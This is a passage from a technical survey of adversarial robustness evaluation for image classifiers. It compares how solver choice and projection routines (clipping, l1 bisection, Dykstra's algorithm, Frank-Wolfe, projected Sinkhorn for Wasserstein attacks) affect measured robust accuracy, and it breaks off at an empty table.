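In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model, some cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. For example, Auto-PGD on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had a success rate of 96.0% without a cap and 92.7% with a 16/255 cap. These rates include only images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

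Because the sets are nested, the results also give lower bounds on some of the gaps, without a certified bound or a new attack. Every adversarial example that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so removing the cap can never reduce the true success rate. Yet Auto-PGD fooled an ImageNet vision transformer on 63.50% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The true success rate without a cap must therefore be at least 78.75%, so the uncapped attack has a gap of at least 15.25 points, or 122 of the 800 images. FMN, a minimum-norm attack, reached 76.00% without a cap, which independently confirms that Auto-PGD had missed many errors.

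So even a design that changes only the projection can produce the wrong order. This may be because the cap helps the search by forcing the attack to spread its changes over more coordinates. Shirian and colleagues say only that a different constraint changes the geometry of the optimisation problem.

Restarts reduced a similar discrepancy. On 700 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, one run of Auto-PGD succeeded on 88.71% of images without a cap and 92.71% with a cap of 64/255. Five runs, keeping the point with the highest loss, raised these rates to 92.43% and 94.43%, so the difference fell from four points to two. With five runs each, the capped attack still succeeded on 18 images that the uncapped attack missed, and the uncapped attack succeeded on four that the capped attack missed. Counting every image on which either attack succeeded, the success rate for the uncapped threat model is 95.0%,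 compared with 92.43% from the uncapped attack alone.

In other settings the gaps do seem to cancel. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using five runs instead of one raised the uncapped success rate by 2.5 points and the capped rate by 2.1 points. The difference between the two threat models was 3.8 points with one run and 4.1 points with five, so an evaluator who needed only that difference would have got nearly the same answer from one run.

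The solver has to run again for each set. Shirian and colleagues also tried clipping each coordinate of the change in finished uncapped adversarial examples to 16/255. The clipped examples succeeded on 46.7% of images with Auto-PGD and 3.8% with FMN, compared with 92.2% and 91.9% when the attacks respected the cap throughout. Clipping removes part of the change without letting the attack use that part of its budget on other coordinates.

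### Rotations and translations

The l1 study compares sets with the same coordinates and nearly the same shape. The case for using one solver is much weaker when the new threat model has a different structure. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies such a threat model. The attacker can rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, describe any such change.

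The experiment compared three solvers. PGD started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range. Grid search tried every combination of 31 angles and five values for each of the two shift directions, 775 in total. The third solver tried ten random combinations and kept the one that was worst for the model. The table shows accuracy under each solver.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Ten random tries | Grid search |
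|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, trained against l-infinity PGD | 98.7% | 81.2% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity PGD | 80.2% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

PGD's gap on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is at least 59.9 points. Less computation can't explain the gap, because 200 steps of PGD need 400 passes through the network, while ten random tries need only ten forward passes. PGD also ranks the two CIFAR-10 networks in the wrong order, with the ordinary network 29 points ahead of the adversarially trained one, whereas grid search leaves it three points behind.

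The choice of solver matters just as much when comparing threat models. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network here resembles the one on which Mądry and colleagues measured 3.5% accuracy under l-infinity PGD. PGD over small rotations and shifts leaves 62.7% accuracy, so an evaluator who ran PGD on both sets would conclude that rotations and shifts are far less harmful. Grid search lowers the accuracy under rotations and shifts to 2.8%, which shrinks the difference between the two sets from 59 points to less than one point. The two networks aren't identical, but this is close to a real case of sets P and Q.

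Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and one shift for several images. The plots had many low peaks, and the MNIST plots also had large flat regions. Under l-infinity, by contrast, the peaks that PGD reached were nearly equal in height. When PGD searches only three parameters, it has few directions in which to leave a poor peak.

PGD could have been stronger in this test. It seems to have had only one starting point, and it probably didn't keep the best point it visited. On an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, PGD left 66.05% accuracy, slightly more than the 65.96% without an attack. Including the original image among the candidates would have prevented this. Ten runs of PGD that also kept their starting points as candidates would do at least as well as the ten random tries. But much of PGD's success would then come from random search, and it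 would still have to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a further 17 points to match the grid.

Grid search also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though probably a tight one here. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that grid search finds the most adversarial examples for rotations and translations. In some of its experiments, increasing the grid from 775 to 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly.

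Grid search isn't generally better than PGD either. When Kaufmann and colleagues used a random grid-based search with 1,000 forward passes per image on their ImageNet-UA attacks, UA2 was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% for PGD. Those attacks have far more control variables than rotations do, and trying five values for each of just ten variables would take nearly ten million combinations. Using either solver for both rotations and wood-grain patterns would therefore badly underestimate one of the threats.

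### One solver, the strongest solver, or both

Using the same solver works well when the constraint sets differ in one controlled respect, such as the presence of a cap. The comparison then measures how much less effective the attack becomes when the constraint changes. Using the same solver is a poor way to decide which of two very different threats is worse.

To judge which threat model is harsher, the evaluator should use the strongest known solver for each, because this brings each measured accuracy as close as possible to its true value. But researchers have improved l-infinity attacks for about a decade, while a new threat model may have only the attack that its inventors wrote. Its measured accuracy is therefore likely to be further above the true value, which will tend to make the new threat look too mild. A finding that it is harsher than the l-infinity threat is thus fairly safe,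 while a finding that it is milder is much less informative.

A paper can report both results instead of choosing between them. Continuing the invented example, suppose one solver leaves 35% accuracy on P and 60% on Q, while the strongest known solvers leave 33% and 25%. The common solver then overstates the true accuracy on Q by at least 35 points, so the comparison based on it is unreliable. The strongest solvers' results suggest that Q is harsher, but 33% is only an upper bound on the true accuracy on P. Proving that Q is harsher would require certifying that the true accuracy on P is above 25%.

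A comparison between threat models could use a common solver for all of them and add a specialised solver wherever one exists. Croce and colleagues take a similar approach in RobustBench, where they supplement AutoAttack with outside adaptive attacks.

The extra computation need not be large. The evaluator can run the specialised solver on a sample of the images, as in the 700-image test of restarts. Where two allowed sets overlap, the evaluator can also check whether each successful example from one set falls within the limits of the other. Any example that does counts as a success there too, without running the model again.

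## When is the projection itself an optimisation problem?

An evaluator who runs one solver on two allowed sets still needs a projection routine for each, and one projection may be much harder to compute than the other. The projection of a proposed point u is the solution of

minimise ‖z − u‖₂² over all points z in the allowed set

Every projection is an optimisation problem. It finds the allowed point closest to the current one in Euclidean distance, even if the threat model uses another distance. PGD solves one of these problems at each step, so an attack with 100 steps and five starting points solves 500 per image. Under l-infinity a formula gives the answer, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

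### Allowed sets by the cost of projection

| Allowed set | How to find the nearest point |
|---|---|
| l-infinity budget with pixel limits | Clip each coordinate |
| l2 budget without pixel limits | Rescale the change |
| l1 budget, or non-negative numbers with a fixed sum (a simplex) | Sort the coordinates, or search for one number |
| l1 or l2 budget with pixel limits | Search for one number |
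| Overlap of several simple convex sets | In general, project onto each in turn, many times |
| Other convex sets | Run an iterative routine |
| Non-convex sets | Sometimes a simple rule, often no reliable method |

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a convex set that includes its boundary, every proposed point has exactly one nearest allowed point. In a non-convex set, several allowed points can be equally near. Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel, and PGD proposes the change (0.3, 0.3). The changes (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) are equally near, so two correct projection routines could return different points.

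Projecting onto that set is simple, because the rule is to keep the largest change. For a more complicated set, a routine may find a point that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest in the set. Liang and colleagues observe that distances outside the lp family often produce complicated non-convex sets, and that nobody can derive a projection formula for most of these sets.

### An l1 budget with pixel limits

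Suppose the proposed change is (0.6, 0.3) and the l1 budget is 0.4. The nearest change within the budget comes from subtracting the same number λ from the size of each coordinate, stopping at zero. Here λ = 0.25 gives (0.35, 0.05), which adds up to 0.4.

A routine can find λ by sorting the d coordinates by size, which takes time proportional to d log d, or by bisection. The total size falls as λ rises, so bisection tries the midpoint of a range around λ, keeps the half that contains λ and repeats. Ten rounds make the range about a thousand times narrower.

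Suppose the first pixel is already at 0.9 and can rise by only 0.1, while the second can rise much further. Clipping (0.35, 0.05) gives (0.1, 0.05), which uses only 0.15 of the budget. The exact joint projection is (0.1, 0.3), which uses all 0.4. Clipping before the l1 projection happens to give the right answer here, but for a proposed change of (0.6, 0.5) it gives (0, 0.4) instead of the nearest allowed change, (0.1, 0.3).

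The exact rule builds the pixel limits into the search:

size of change i = min( max(|u_i − x_i| − λ, 0), r_i )

Here x is the original input, and r_i is the distance that pixel i can move in the proposed direction before it reaches 0 or 1. If λ = 0 already keeps the total within the budget, the routine is finished. Otherwise, it searches for the λ at which the total equals the budget. Shirian and colleagues added their cap on each coordinate by lowering r_i wherever the cap was tighter than the pixel limit. They found λ by bisection. For an l2 budget with pixel limits, the search is similar, but the routine divides all changes by a common factor instead of subtracting λ.

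### The l1 version of Auto-PGD

Earlier l1 versions of PGD projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped. In 2021, Croce and Hein proved that the perturbation this produces never has a larger l1 norm than the one from the exact projection and, under fairly weak conditions, has a strictly smaller one. In their simulation, projecting and then clipping gave points far inside the allowed set when a step changed fewer than 50 coordinates. SLIDE, one of the earlier attacks, changes about 31 coordinates per step on CIFAR-10.

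The pixel limits also change the best step. With an l1 budget alone, the best step for a linear loss changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. With pixel limits, it moves that coordinate as far as the limits allow, then the one with the next-largest gradient, and so on until it has used up the budget. For a budget of 12 and random pixel values, Croce and Hein calculated that this step changes about 25 coordinates on average.

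Their l1 version of Auto-PGD uses the exact projection and adjusts how many coordinates it changes:

1. It begins with steps that change a fifth of all coordinates, using the whole budget as the step size.
2. After every 4% of the steps, it counts the coordinates changed in the best point so far. Each of the next steps changes two-thirds as many.
3. If this number has fallen by no more than 5% since the last check, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise, it resets the step size to the whole budget and continues from the best point.

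A stronger variant uses three times the permitted budget for the first 30% of its steps, twice the permitted budget for the next 30%, and the permitted budget itself for the last 40%. Each time the budget shrinks, it projects the current point onto the smaller set. An attack may therefore leave the allowed set along the way, as long as its final point is inside.

Croce and Hein compared this variant with SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 models, giving each attack one run of 100 steps at a budget of 12. The variant reduced accuracy more than SLIDE did on 11 models, by between 1.4 and 11.7 percentage points. On the other model, a k-winners-take-all network with masked gradients, accuracy was 33.3% under SLIDE and 41.4% under the variant. An l1 version of Square Attack lowered accuracy on that network to 20.2%. Croce and Hein had to use the exact projection in Square Attack too, because clipping alone gave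 poor results.

These differences don't isolate the effect of the projection, because the new attack also chooses its steps differently. In a separate test on two models, Croce and Hein ran the old and new attacks with both projection routines. The exact routine did better in almost all cases. It helped their own attack a lot but the older ones only slightly, so the step rule probably accounts for much of the advantage over SLIDE. The exact projection added little computation. On 1,000 images, the new attack took 27 seconds and SLIDE about 25.

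### Dykstra's algorithm

Dykstra's algorithm can project onto an overlap of simple sets even when the problem doesn't reduce to a search for one number, because it needs only a projection routine for each set. It projects onto the sets in turn and stores the displacement from each projection. Before it projects onto the same set again, it subtracts the stored displacement from the current point. In the l1 example, the first projection moves the point by (−0.25, −0.25), so the second round starts from (0.1, 0.05) + (0.25, 0.25) = (0.35, 0.30).

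| Round | After the l1 projection | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.350, 0.050) | (0.100, 0.050) |
| 2 | (0.225, 0.175) | (0.100, 0.175) |
| 3 | (0.163, 0.238) | (0.100, 0.238) |
| 4 | (0.131, 0.269) | (0.100, 0.269) |

The first round gives the same point as the shortcut, (0.1, 0.05). This point already lies in both sets, so the algorithm would stop there without the stored displacements. With them, each further round halves the distance to the exact answer, (0.1, 0.3).

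Progress can be far slower than this. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Dykstra's algorithm* that the algorithm can stall for arbitrarily long, even when the two sets are a line and a square. One example uses the line x + y = 0.5 and the square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). From the starting point (26, −25.5), the nearest common point is (0.5, 0), but the projection onto the square gives the corner (1, 0) for the first 101 rounds while the stored displacement slowly changes. From (251, −250.5), the stall lasts 1,001 rounds. A routine that stops when its output stops changing would return (1, 0), which isn't on the line.

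PGD usually proposes points much closer to the allowed set, but Dykstra's algorithm can still be slow. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) limits the total cost of moving brightness between pixels. The attack solves for a table of how much brightness moves between each pair of pixels. Each row must be non-negative and add up to the original brightness of its pixel, and the total cost must stay within a budget. Projecting onto either condition alone is easy, but Dykstra's algorithm converged slowly on both together in a test with just 100 pixels, so Wu and colleagues used bisection instead. Their routine subtracts λ times the moving cost from each entry, projects each row onto its simplex, and adjusts λ until the total cost is within the budget.

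*Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (2025) shows how to keep the original algorithm. The method detects a stall and calculates what the stored displacements will be when the stall ends, in a single step that takes little computation. The analysis covers only sets with flat faces, such as the line and the square.

### How an inexact projection affects measured accuracy

If a projection routine returns an allowed point too far inside the set, the attack is valid but weak, so measured robust accuracy may be much too high. Running the attack for longer may not help. Suppose each step adds 0.01 to the change to an image, and the routine then shrinks the total change by 10%. The change stays below 0.09 however many steps the attack takes, because at 0.09 the shrinkage cancels the step. With steps of 0.1, the limit is 0.9. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern with projected Sinkhorn,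 an earlier approximate routine for their threat model. With small steps, the attack stayed near the original image and barely lowered accuracy.

If the projection routine returns a point outside the allowed set, measured accuracy may be too low. Wu and colleagues' routine ignored the limits on pixel values, so some of its images had pixels brighter than white. On MNIST, at their smallest budget, measured accuracy under PGD with this routine was 42.6%. It was 63.4% after a final repair step moved every image back into the full allowed set. The second figure is a valid upper bound, but it may be too high because PGD did not search again after the repair.

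If the set is convex and contains the original input, the evaluator can repair a point outside the set with little computation by shrinking the whole change towards zero until it satisfies every limit. This restores a valid bound, though the repaired point may lie too far inside the set.

A slow projection leaves time for fewer PGD steps. If a forward and a backward pass together take 10 milliseconds and each projection takes 90, ten seconds allow 100 steps, compared with nearly 1,000 with a fast projection. The attack may stop too early and overestimate robust accuracy. Counting only passes leaves out projection time, so a comparison between sets with different projections should also report running time. Slow projections can also lead researchers to search a smaller set. For an ImageNet photograph, Wu and colleagues' table would have more than 22 billion entries, so they let brightness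 move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood. Every image they found was still valid under the original threat model, but the attack could no longer reach the whole set.

A slow attack doesn't necessarily have a slow projection. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, compared PGD with Frank-Wolfe under l1 budgets. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-56, one step took about 162 milliseconds with PGD and 1.3 milliseconds with Frank-Wolfe. But FGSM, which needs no l1 projection, took 154 milliseconds, so the projection can't explain most of the difference.

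Their accuracy figures are also weak evidence against PGD. With the largest budget for MNIST, three steps of PGD lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression model only from 92.68% to 92.63%, while one step of Frank-Wolfe lowered it to 87.22%. PGD thus left accuracy at least five percentage points higher than it could have been, even on a very simple model. It spread its small l1 budget over more than 500 pixels, which suggests that its step direction was poorly suited to l1.

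### Frank-Wolfe

The Frank-Wolfe method replaces the projection with a linear problem. If g is the gradient of the loss at the current point, each step computes

v = the allowed point that maximises the inner product of g and v

new point = (1 − γ) · old point + γ · v, with γ between 0 and 1

The new point lies on the straight line between two allowed points, so in a convex set it is always allowed. In a non-convex set it may not be. For common budgets, the linear problem has a simple solution:

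| Budget | Change from the original input to v |
|---|---|
| l-infinity | ε · sign(g) |
| l2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂ |
| l1 | ε in the direction of the gradient, on the coordinate where it is largest |
| l1 with pixel limits | Move coordinates to their limits, largest gradient first, until the budget runs out |

The linear problem should include the pixel limits. In the two-pixel example, suppose the gradient is (2, 1). Without the limits, the solution puts the whole budget on the first pixel, giving (0.4, 0), which clipping reduces to (0.1, 0). With the limits, the solution is (0.1, 0.3). *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) clipped after each step, which did no harm in its experiments because they used an l-infinity budget.

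Chen and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 250 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05. PGD and Frank-Wolfe both succeeded on every image, so they gave the same robust accuracy at that budget. PGD took 8.7 steps on average, and Frank-Wolfe took 4.8. The final change had an average size of 0.049 for PGD and 0.019 for Frank-Wolfe. Each Frank-Wolfe step first shrinks the existing change by the factor 1 − γ, which helps to keep it small.

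Comparing Frank-Wolfe with PGD is difficult because they differ in more than how they handle the constraint. PGD's step size is a distance, while Frank-Wolfe's γ is a fraction of the way to v. A common rule sets γ to 2/(k + 2) at step k, counting from zero, so γ shrinks over the run, while PGD's step size may stay fixed. Frank-Wolfe under l1 may also change one coordinate per step, while PGD changes many. If the model's accuracy differs under the two attacks, any of these differences could be the cause.

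The Frank-Wolfe gap is a common measure of progress for both attacks. It is the inner product of g with v minus the current point, which equals the largest rise in loss that a linear approximation predicts within the allowed set. The gap is zero when no allowed direction raises this approximation. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a smooth loss, the smallest gap reached in T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The loss can still have a higher peak elsewhere when the gap is zero, so the Frank-Wolfe gap can't determine the optimisation gap in robust accuracy.

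The linear problem can also be difficult to solve. Wu and colleagues give a small example in which half of one pixel's brightness should move to another pixel. At the correct λ, moving none, half or all of the brightness scores equally well, but moving all of it exceeds the budget. A tiny rounding error can therefore produce a point outside the set. They avoid this by adding a smoothing term that makes the solution unique but only approximately correct.

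### Penalty and Lagrangian methods

A penalty method removes the constraint and subtracts a charge for breaking it:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) − c · max(0, D(d) − ε)²

D(d) is the size of the change in whatever distance the threat model uses, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty method needs only the gradient of D, so it also works for sets that have no projection formula. But the best point of the penalised problem usually lies slightly outside the allowed set. If the loss rises by 3 per unit of change and the budget is 0.2, the best change is 0.2 + 3/(2c), which is 0.35 for c = 10 and 0.2015 for c = 1,000. A large c reduces the excess but makes the penalty so steep that the solver may need very small steps.

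A Lagrangian method adjusts the price of the constraint during the search. It maximises

L(f(x + d), y) − λ · (D(d) − ε)

and updates the price after each round by

λ ← max( 0, λ + ρ · (D(d) − ε) )

The positive number ρ sets how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the perturbation is over budget and falls, but never below zero, while it is under budget. An augmented Lagrangian method combines this multiplier with a quadratic penalty, so it can approach the constraint without c having to grow indefinitely.

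The search may still end outside the set. Liang and colleagues' general-purpose solver, PWCF, reports how far its result violates the constraints. PGD can stop after any step and return a valid point, but a penalty method stopped at the same moment may have no valid point to return. The comparison therefore depends on how the evaluator selects or repairs the penalty method's points. Any search for a good c also uses passes.

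The number of steps can also matter greatly. Croce and Hein tested ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, on a CIFAR-10 model trained for l2 robustness. At an l1 budget of 12, ALMA reduced accuracy to 45.2% with 100 steps and 32.4% with 1,000, using its default settings for each length. Their l1 version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 27.1% with 100 steps. ALMA is 18 points behind when both attacks get 100 steps, but giving ALMA 1,000 steps removes most of that difference.

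### Changing the variables

Sometimes a formula can turn any list of numbers w into an allowed input T(w). The attacker then solves

maximise L(f(T(w)), y) over all w

without any constraint. Under l-infinity, let a_i and b_i be the lowest and highest values allowed for pixel i, after taking both the budget and the pixel limits into account. One suitable formula is

T(w)_i = a_i + (b_i − a_i) · (1 + tanh w_i)/2

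Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises over w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel stays between 0 and 1 without a projection. The control variables in the rebuilt ImageNet-UA are a related idea, but they still need a projection.

The substitution changes the slope the solver follows. When a pixel is 99% of the way through its range, a small change in w_i moves it only about a twenty-fifth as far as the same change would from the middle. The pixel would reach the edge of its range only if w_i were infinite, so the search can approach a corner of the allowed set but never reach it. PGD reaches corners easily, as it did in the linear example with two inputs.

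A step of 0.01 in w is therefore not equivalent to a step of 0.01 in the pixels, and uniformly random values of w don't give uniformly random images, so the evaluator can't simply copy PGD's step size and starting distribution. The formula must also reach, or come arbitrarily close to, every point in the allowed set. Otherwise, the attack searches a smaller set than PGD does.

An evaluator can measure some of these effects on a set where PGD's projection is exact. For instance, running PGD with and without the change of variables under l-infinity, on the same model with the same number of passes, shows how much accuracy the change alone gains or loses. The same check works for Frank-Wolfe and penalty methods, although the result may not carry over fully to a set with a different shape.

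## How much did the projection routine change the results for Wasserstein attacks?

Wu and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with three versions of PGD with the same Wasserstein budget, and measured robust accuracies of 85.7%, 65.6% and 3.4%. The first two versions differed only in how accurately they computed the projection. The third used an exact projection but also searched over different variables and took different steps. Another group cut the measured accuracy of a more robust network from 82% to 20%, mainly by changing the steps.

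### The cost of moving brightness

The Wasserstein distance between two images is the least total work needed to turn one into the other by moving brightness between pixels. The work for each move is the amount of brightness times the distance it travels. Researchers usually scale the images first so that the pixel brightnesses in each image add up to 1.

Suppose a row of three pixels has brightness (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the second gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 from the original. Moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the third gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which is a distance of 0.2, because the brightness moves twice as far. The two changes have the same size in l-infinity, l2 and l1, since those distances don't depend on where the pixels are.

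For a single row of pixels, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, give a simple formula, which adds up the absolute differences between the running totals. The running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the original and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 for the last image, so the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. For two-dimensional images, computing the distance is an optimisation problem:

W(x, z) = the minimum of the sum of Π_ij · C_ij over all transport plans Π that turn x into z

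A transport plan is a table Π whose entry Π_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j. The entries are non-negative, each row adds up to the original brightness of its pixel, and each column adds up to the new brightness of its pixel. C_ij is the distance between pixels i and j.

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed this distance as a threat model for images. They argued that it suits small shifts, rotations and distortions, which can change many pixel values a lot while moving brightness only a short way. A budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel or 5% by two.

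### Projected Sinkhorn

A transport plan for a 784-pixel MNIST image has 614,656 entries, so a general-purpose solver would take far too long to compute the projection after every step. Wong and colleagues solved an easier problem instead:

minimise ½‖w − z‖₂² + γ · (sum of Π_ij log Π_ij)

Here w is the image after the gradient step and z is the projected image. The plan Π must turn the original image into z without exceeding the transport budget. The second part is the entropy term, weighted by γ. This term is lowest when each pixel spreads its brightness evenly over many destinations. Adding it allows a fast algorithm that alternately rescales the plan's rows, adjusts its columns and updates the multiplier that enforces the budget. The algorithm is called projected Sinkhorn because it resembles Sinkhorn's method for approximating Wasserstein distances.

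To save more time, Wong and colleagues introduced the 5-by-5 neighbourhood limit mentioned above. With this limit, a projection for CIFAR-10 took 30 to 40 rounds. With 3-by-3 neighbourhoods, the attack could not reduce one robust MNIST network's accuracy below 41%, while larger neighbourhoods all worked about equally well.

The projected image always stays within the budget, because the true distance cannot exceed the cost of any plan that produces the image. But it can be much closer to the original than the budget requires. If two equally bright neighbours swap 10% of their brightness, the image stays the same, yet the swap lowers the entropy term and counts towards the cost. Where neighbours differ in brightness, the same kind of swap blurs the image. Wong and colleagues noticed that a strong entropy term made adversarial examples harder to find. At weights of 0.1 and 1, the blurring was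 so severe that they found none. They settled on weights of 1/1,000 for MNIST and 1/3,000 for CIFAR-10.

The attack on a CIFAR-10 network started with a budget of 0.001 and multiplied it by 1.17 every ten steps until it succeeded or had taken 400 steps. At a budget of 0.1, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training with projected Sinkhorn raised accuracy at that budget to 76%.

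### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues made the transport plan itself the variable. Adding up its columns gives the new image, so the attack becomes

maximise L(f(column sums of Π), y) over all Π with non-negative entries, row sums equal to x, and total cost at most ε times the total brightness

The projection uses the bisection routine described above. It puts a price λ on the transport cost, which optimisers call dualising the constraint.

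For example, suppose all the brightness of a three-pixel image starts in the first pixel and the budget is 0.6. A gradient step produces the row (0.5, 0.6, 0.2), whose entries are the amounts of brightness that stay, move one pixel and move two pixels.

| Price λ | Row after subtracting the cost | Nearest row that adds up to 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.60, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | 0.7 |
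| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | (0.50, 0.55, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.6 |

With a penalty of 0, the plan exceeds the budget, and with a penalty of 0.1, it leaves some of the budget unused. At 0.05, the transport cost is exactly 0.6. A real image has many rows, but they share the same penalty, so the routine still searches for only one number. In practice, 15 rounds of bisection were enough.

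This routine finds the nearest plan, which might not produce the nearest image. PGD over plans can therefore follow a different path from PGD over images, even if both projections are exact.

In the linear problem of the Frank-Wolfe version, the brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j is proportional to exp((g_j − λ · C_ij)/γ), where g_j is the gradient at pixel j, and bisection again finds λ. This formula comes from the smoothing term, which is also an entropy term. The entropy term probably does less harm here than in projected Sinkhorn, because Wu and colleagues rescale the gradient at each step so that its largest entry is 1. In projected Sinkhorn, the squared distance can shrink almost to zero, so the entropy term dominates.

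### A test with a known answer

Wu and colleagues first checked the algorithms on a convex problem. They generated two random images of 400 pixels at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto the set of images within 0.5 of the other. The exact projection lies at a distance of 0.5, on the edge of that set. As the entropy weight decreased, projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances of 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437, and the number of rounds rose from 28 to 205. At a still smaller weight, the computation failed numerically.

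With the budget raised to 1, the image was already inside the set, so projection should not have moved it. Projected Sinkhorn still moved it inward, to between 0.356 and 0.555. PGD over plans and Frank-Wolfe, each run until it converged, gave 0.500 for the first problem and 0.797 for this second one.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The next table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network at three budgets.

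| Solver | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/3,000 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| PGD, projected Sinkhorn, γ = 1/10,000 | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| PGD over plans, exact projection | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe over plans | 33.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |

At a budget of 0.005, the original attack's optimisation gap was at least 82.3 percentage points. Reducing the entropy weight to make the projection more exact lowered the model's accuracy by 20.1 points. Nothing else changed, so those points are due to the projection. The test could not go further because a weight of 1/20,000 caused numerical errors.

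The remaining 62.2 points are harder to attribute because the variables, the steps and the projection all changed together. The Sinkhorn attacks used the sign of the gradient and a step size of 0.1 in image space, while PGD over plans kept the relative sizes of the gradient's entries and used a step size of 0.01.

Wong and colleagues needed a budget of 0.1 to reduce this network's accuracy to 3%, and the new attacks achieved nearly the same result with a twentieth of that budget. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues measured how much of a budget of 0.5 each attack used. The images from projected Sinkhorn were an average distance of 0.11 from the originals, while those from PGD with exact projection averaged 0.49 before a final repair of the pixel values.

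The entropy term also affected how the perturbations looked. Wong and colleagues had observed that Wasserstein perturbations followed the shapes in the image and took this to be a feature of the threat model. With little or no entropy, Wu and colleagues found perturbations that changed only a few pixels and no longer followed the shapes. Increasing the entropy weight in Frank-Wolfe brought the shapes back. Their explanation is that entropy spreads the flow between neighbouring pixels, and these flows cancel in flat regions but not at edges, so the perturbation traces outlines.

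### Enforcing valid pixel values

The exact routine does not enforce the pixel limits, and some pixels went far above them. In one batch of MNIST images, the brightest pixel reached 4.1 times white, and up to 15.8% of an image's brightness lay above the white level. Clipping would remove this brightness, but the Wasserstein distance to the original image would then be undefined because the two images would have different total brightness.

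Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a second routine that adds a penalty for each pixel that exceeds the maximum value. It took too long to run after every step, so they used it only once, at the end of the attack. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.005, accuracy was 0.2% before this repair and 3.4% after it. On 100 ImageNet images, it rose from 0% to 7%. They had no efficient way to repair the images from projected Sinkhorn, so they evaluated them unrepaired, which can only have made that attack look stronger.

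The repair could weaken an attack badly. On the MNIST network that Wong and colleagues had trained adversarially, accuracy under repaired Frank-Wolfe examples rose from 4.8% at a budget of 0.1 to 39.6% at a budget of 0.5. Without the repair, accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero over the same budgets. Every example within 0.1 is also within 0.5, so an evaluator can reuse the repaired examples from 0.1 at the larger budget and report an accuracy of at most 4.8% there too.

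### Changing the steps

Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) kept a Sinkhorn-type projection in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, but they first corrected the threat model. The earlier definition scaled both images to the same total brightness before comparing them, so darkening every pixel by the same factor left the distance at zero. When they divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30, the adversarially trained network of Wong and colleagues misclassified 86% of them. The earlier attack never exploited this flaw because it restored the original total brightness. The corrected definition requires both images to have the same total brightness and pixel values between 0 and 1.

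Hu and colleagues also found an error in earlier implementations, which clipped pixel values after the projection even though clipping can increase the Wasserstein distance. The weak projection had hidden this error, because images from the earlier attack often used less than half the budget and so rarely exceeded it. When they combined stronger steps with the original projection, the clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%.

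Their own routine builds the pixel limits into the Sinkhorn problem and stops only once the plan is at most 1% over budget. In their tests on an ordinary MNIST network, correcting the projection made the attack slightly weaker, raising the average budget needed to fool the network from 0.443 to 0.460. Adding the new steps made the attack much stronger, reducing that average to 0.135.

Hu and colleagues allowed one step to change a pixel by up to 6% of the image's total brightness, far more than before. They also replaced the sign of the gradient with the l2 step, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. To compare the two kinds of step fairly, they made the largest change to any pixel the same for both.

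The table gives accuracies for the adversarially trained networks of Wong and colleagues. The column headings are budgets multiplied by the number of pixels.

| Steps | CIFAR-10, 50 | CIFAR-10, 100 | CIFAR-10, 200 | MNIST, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
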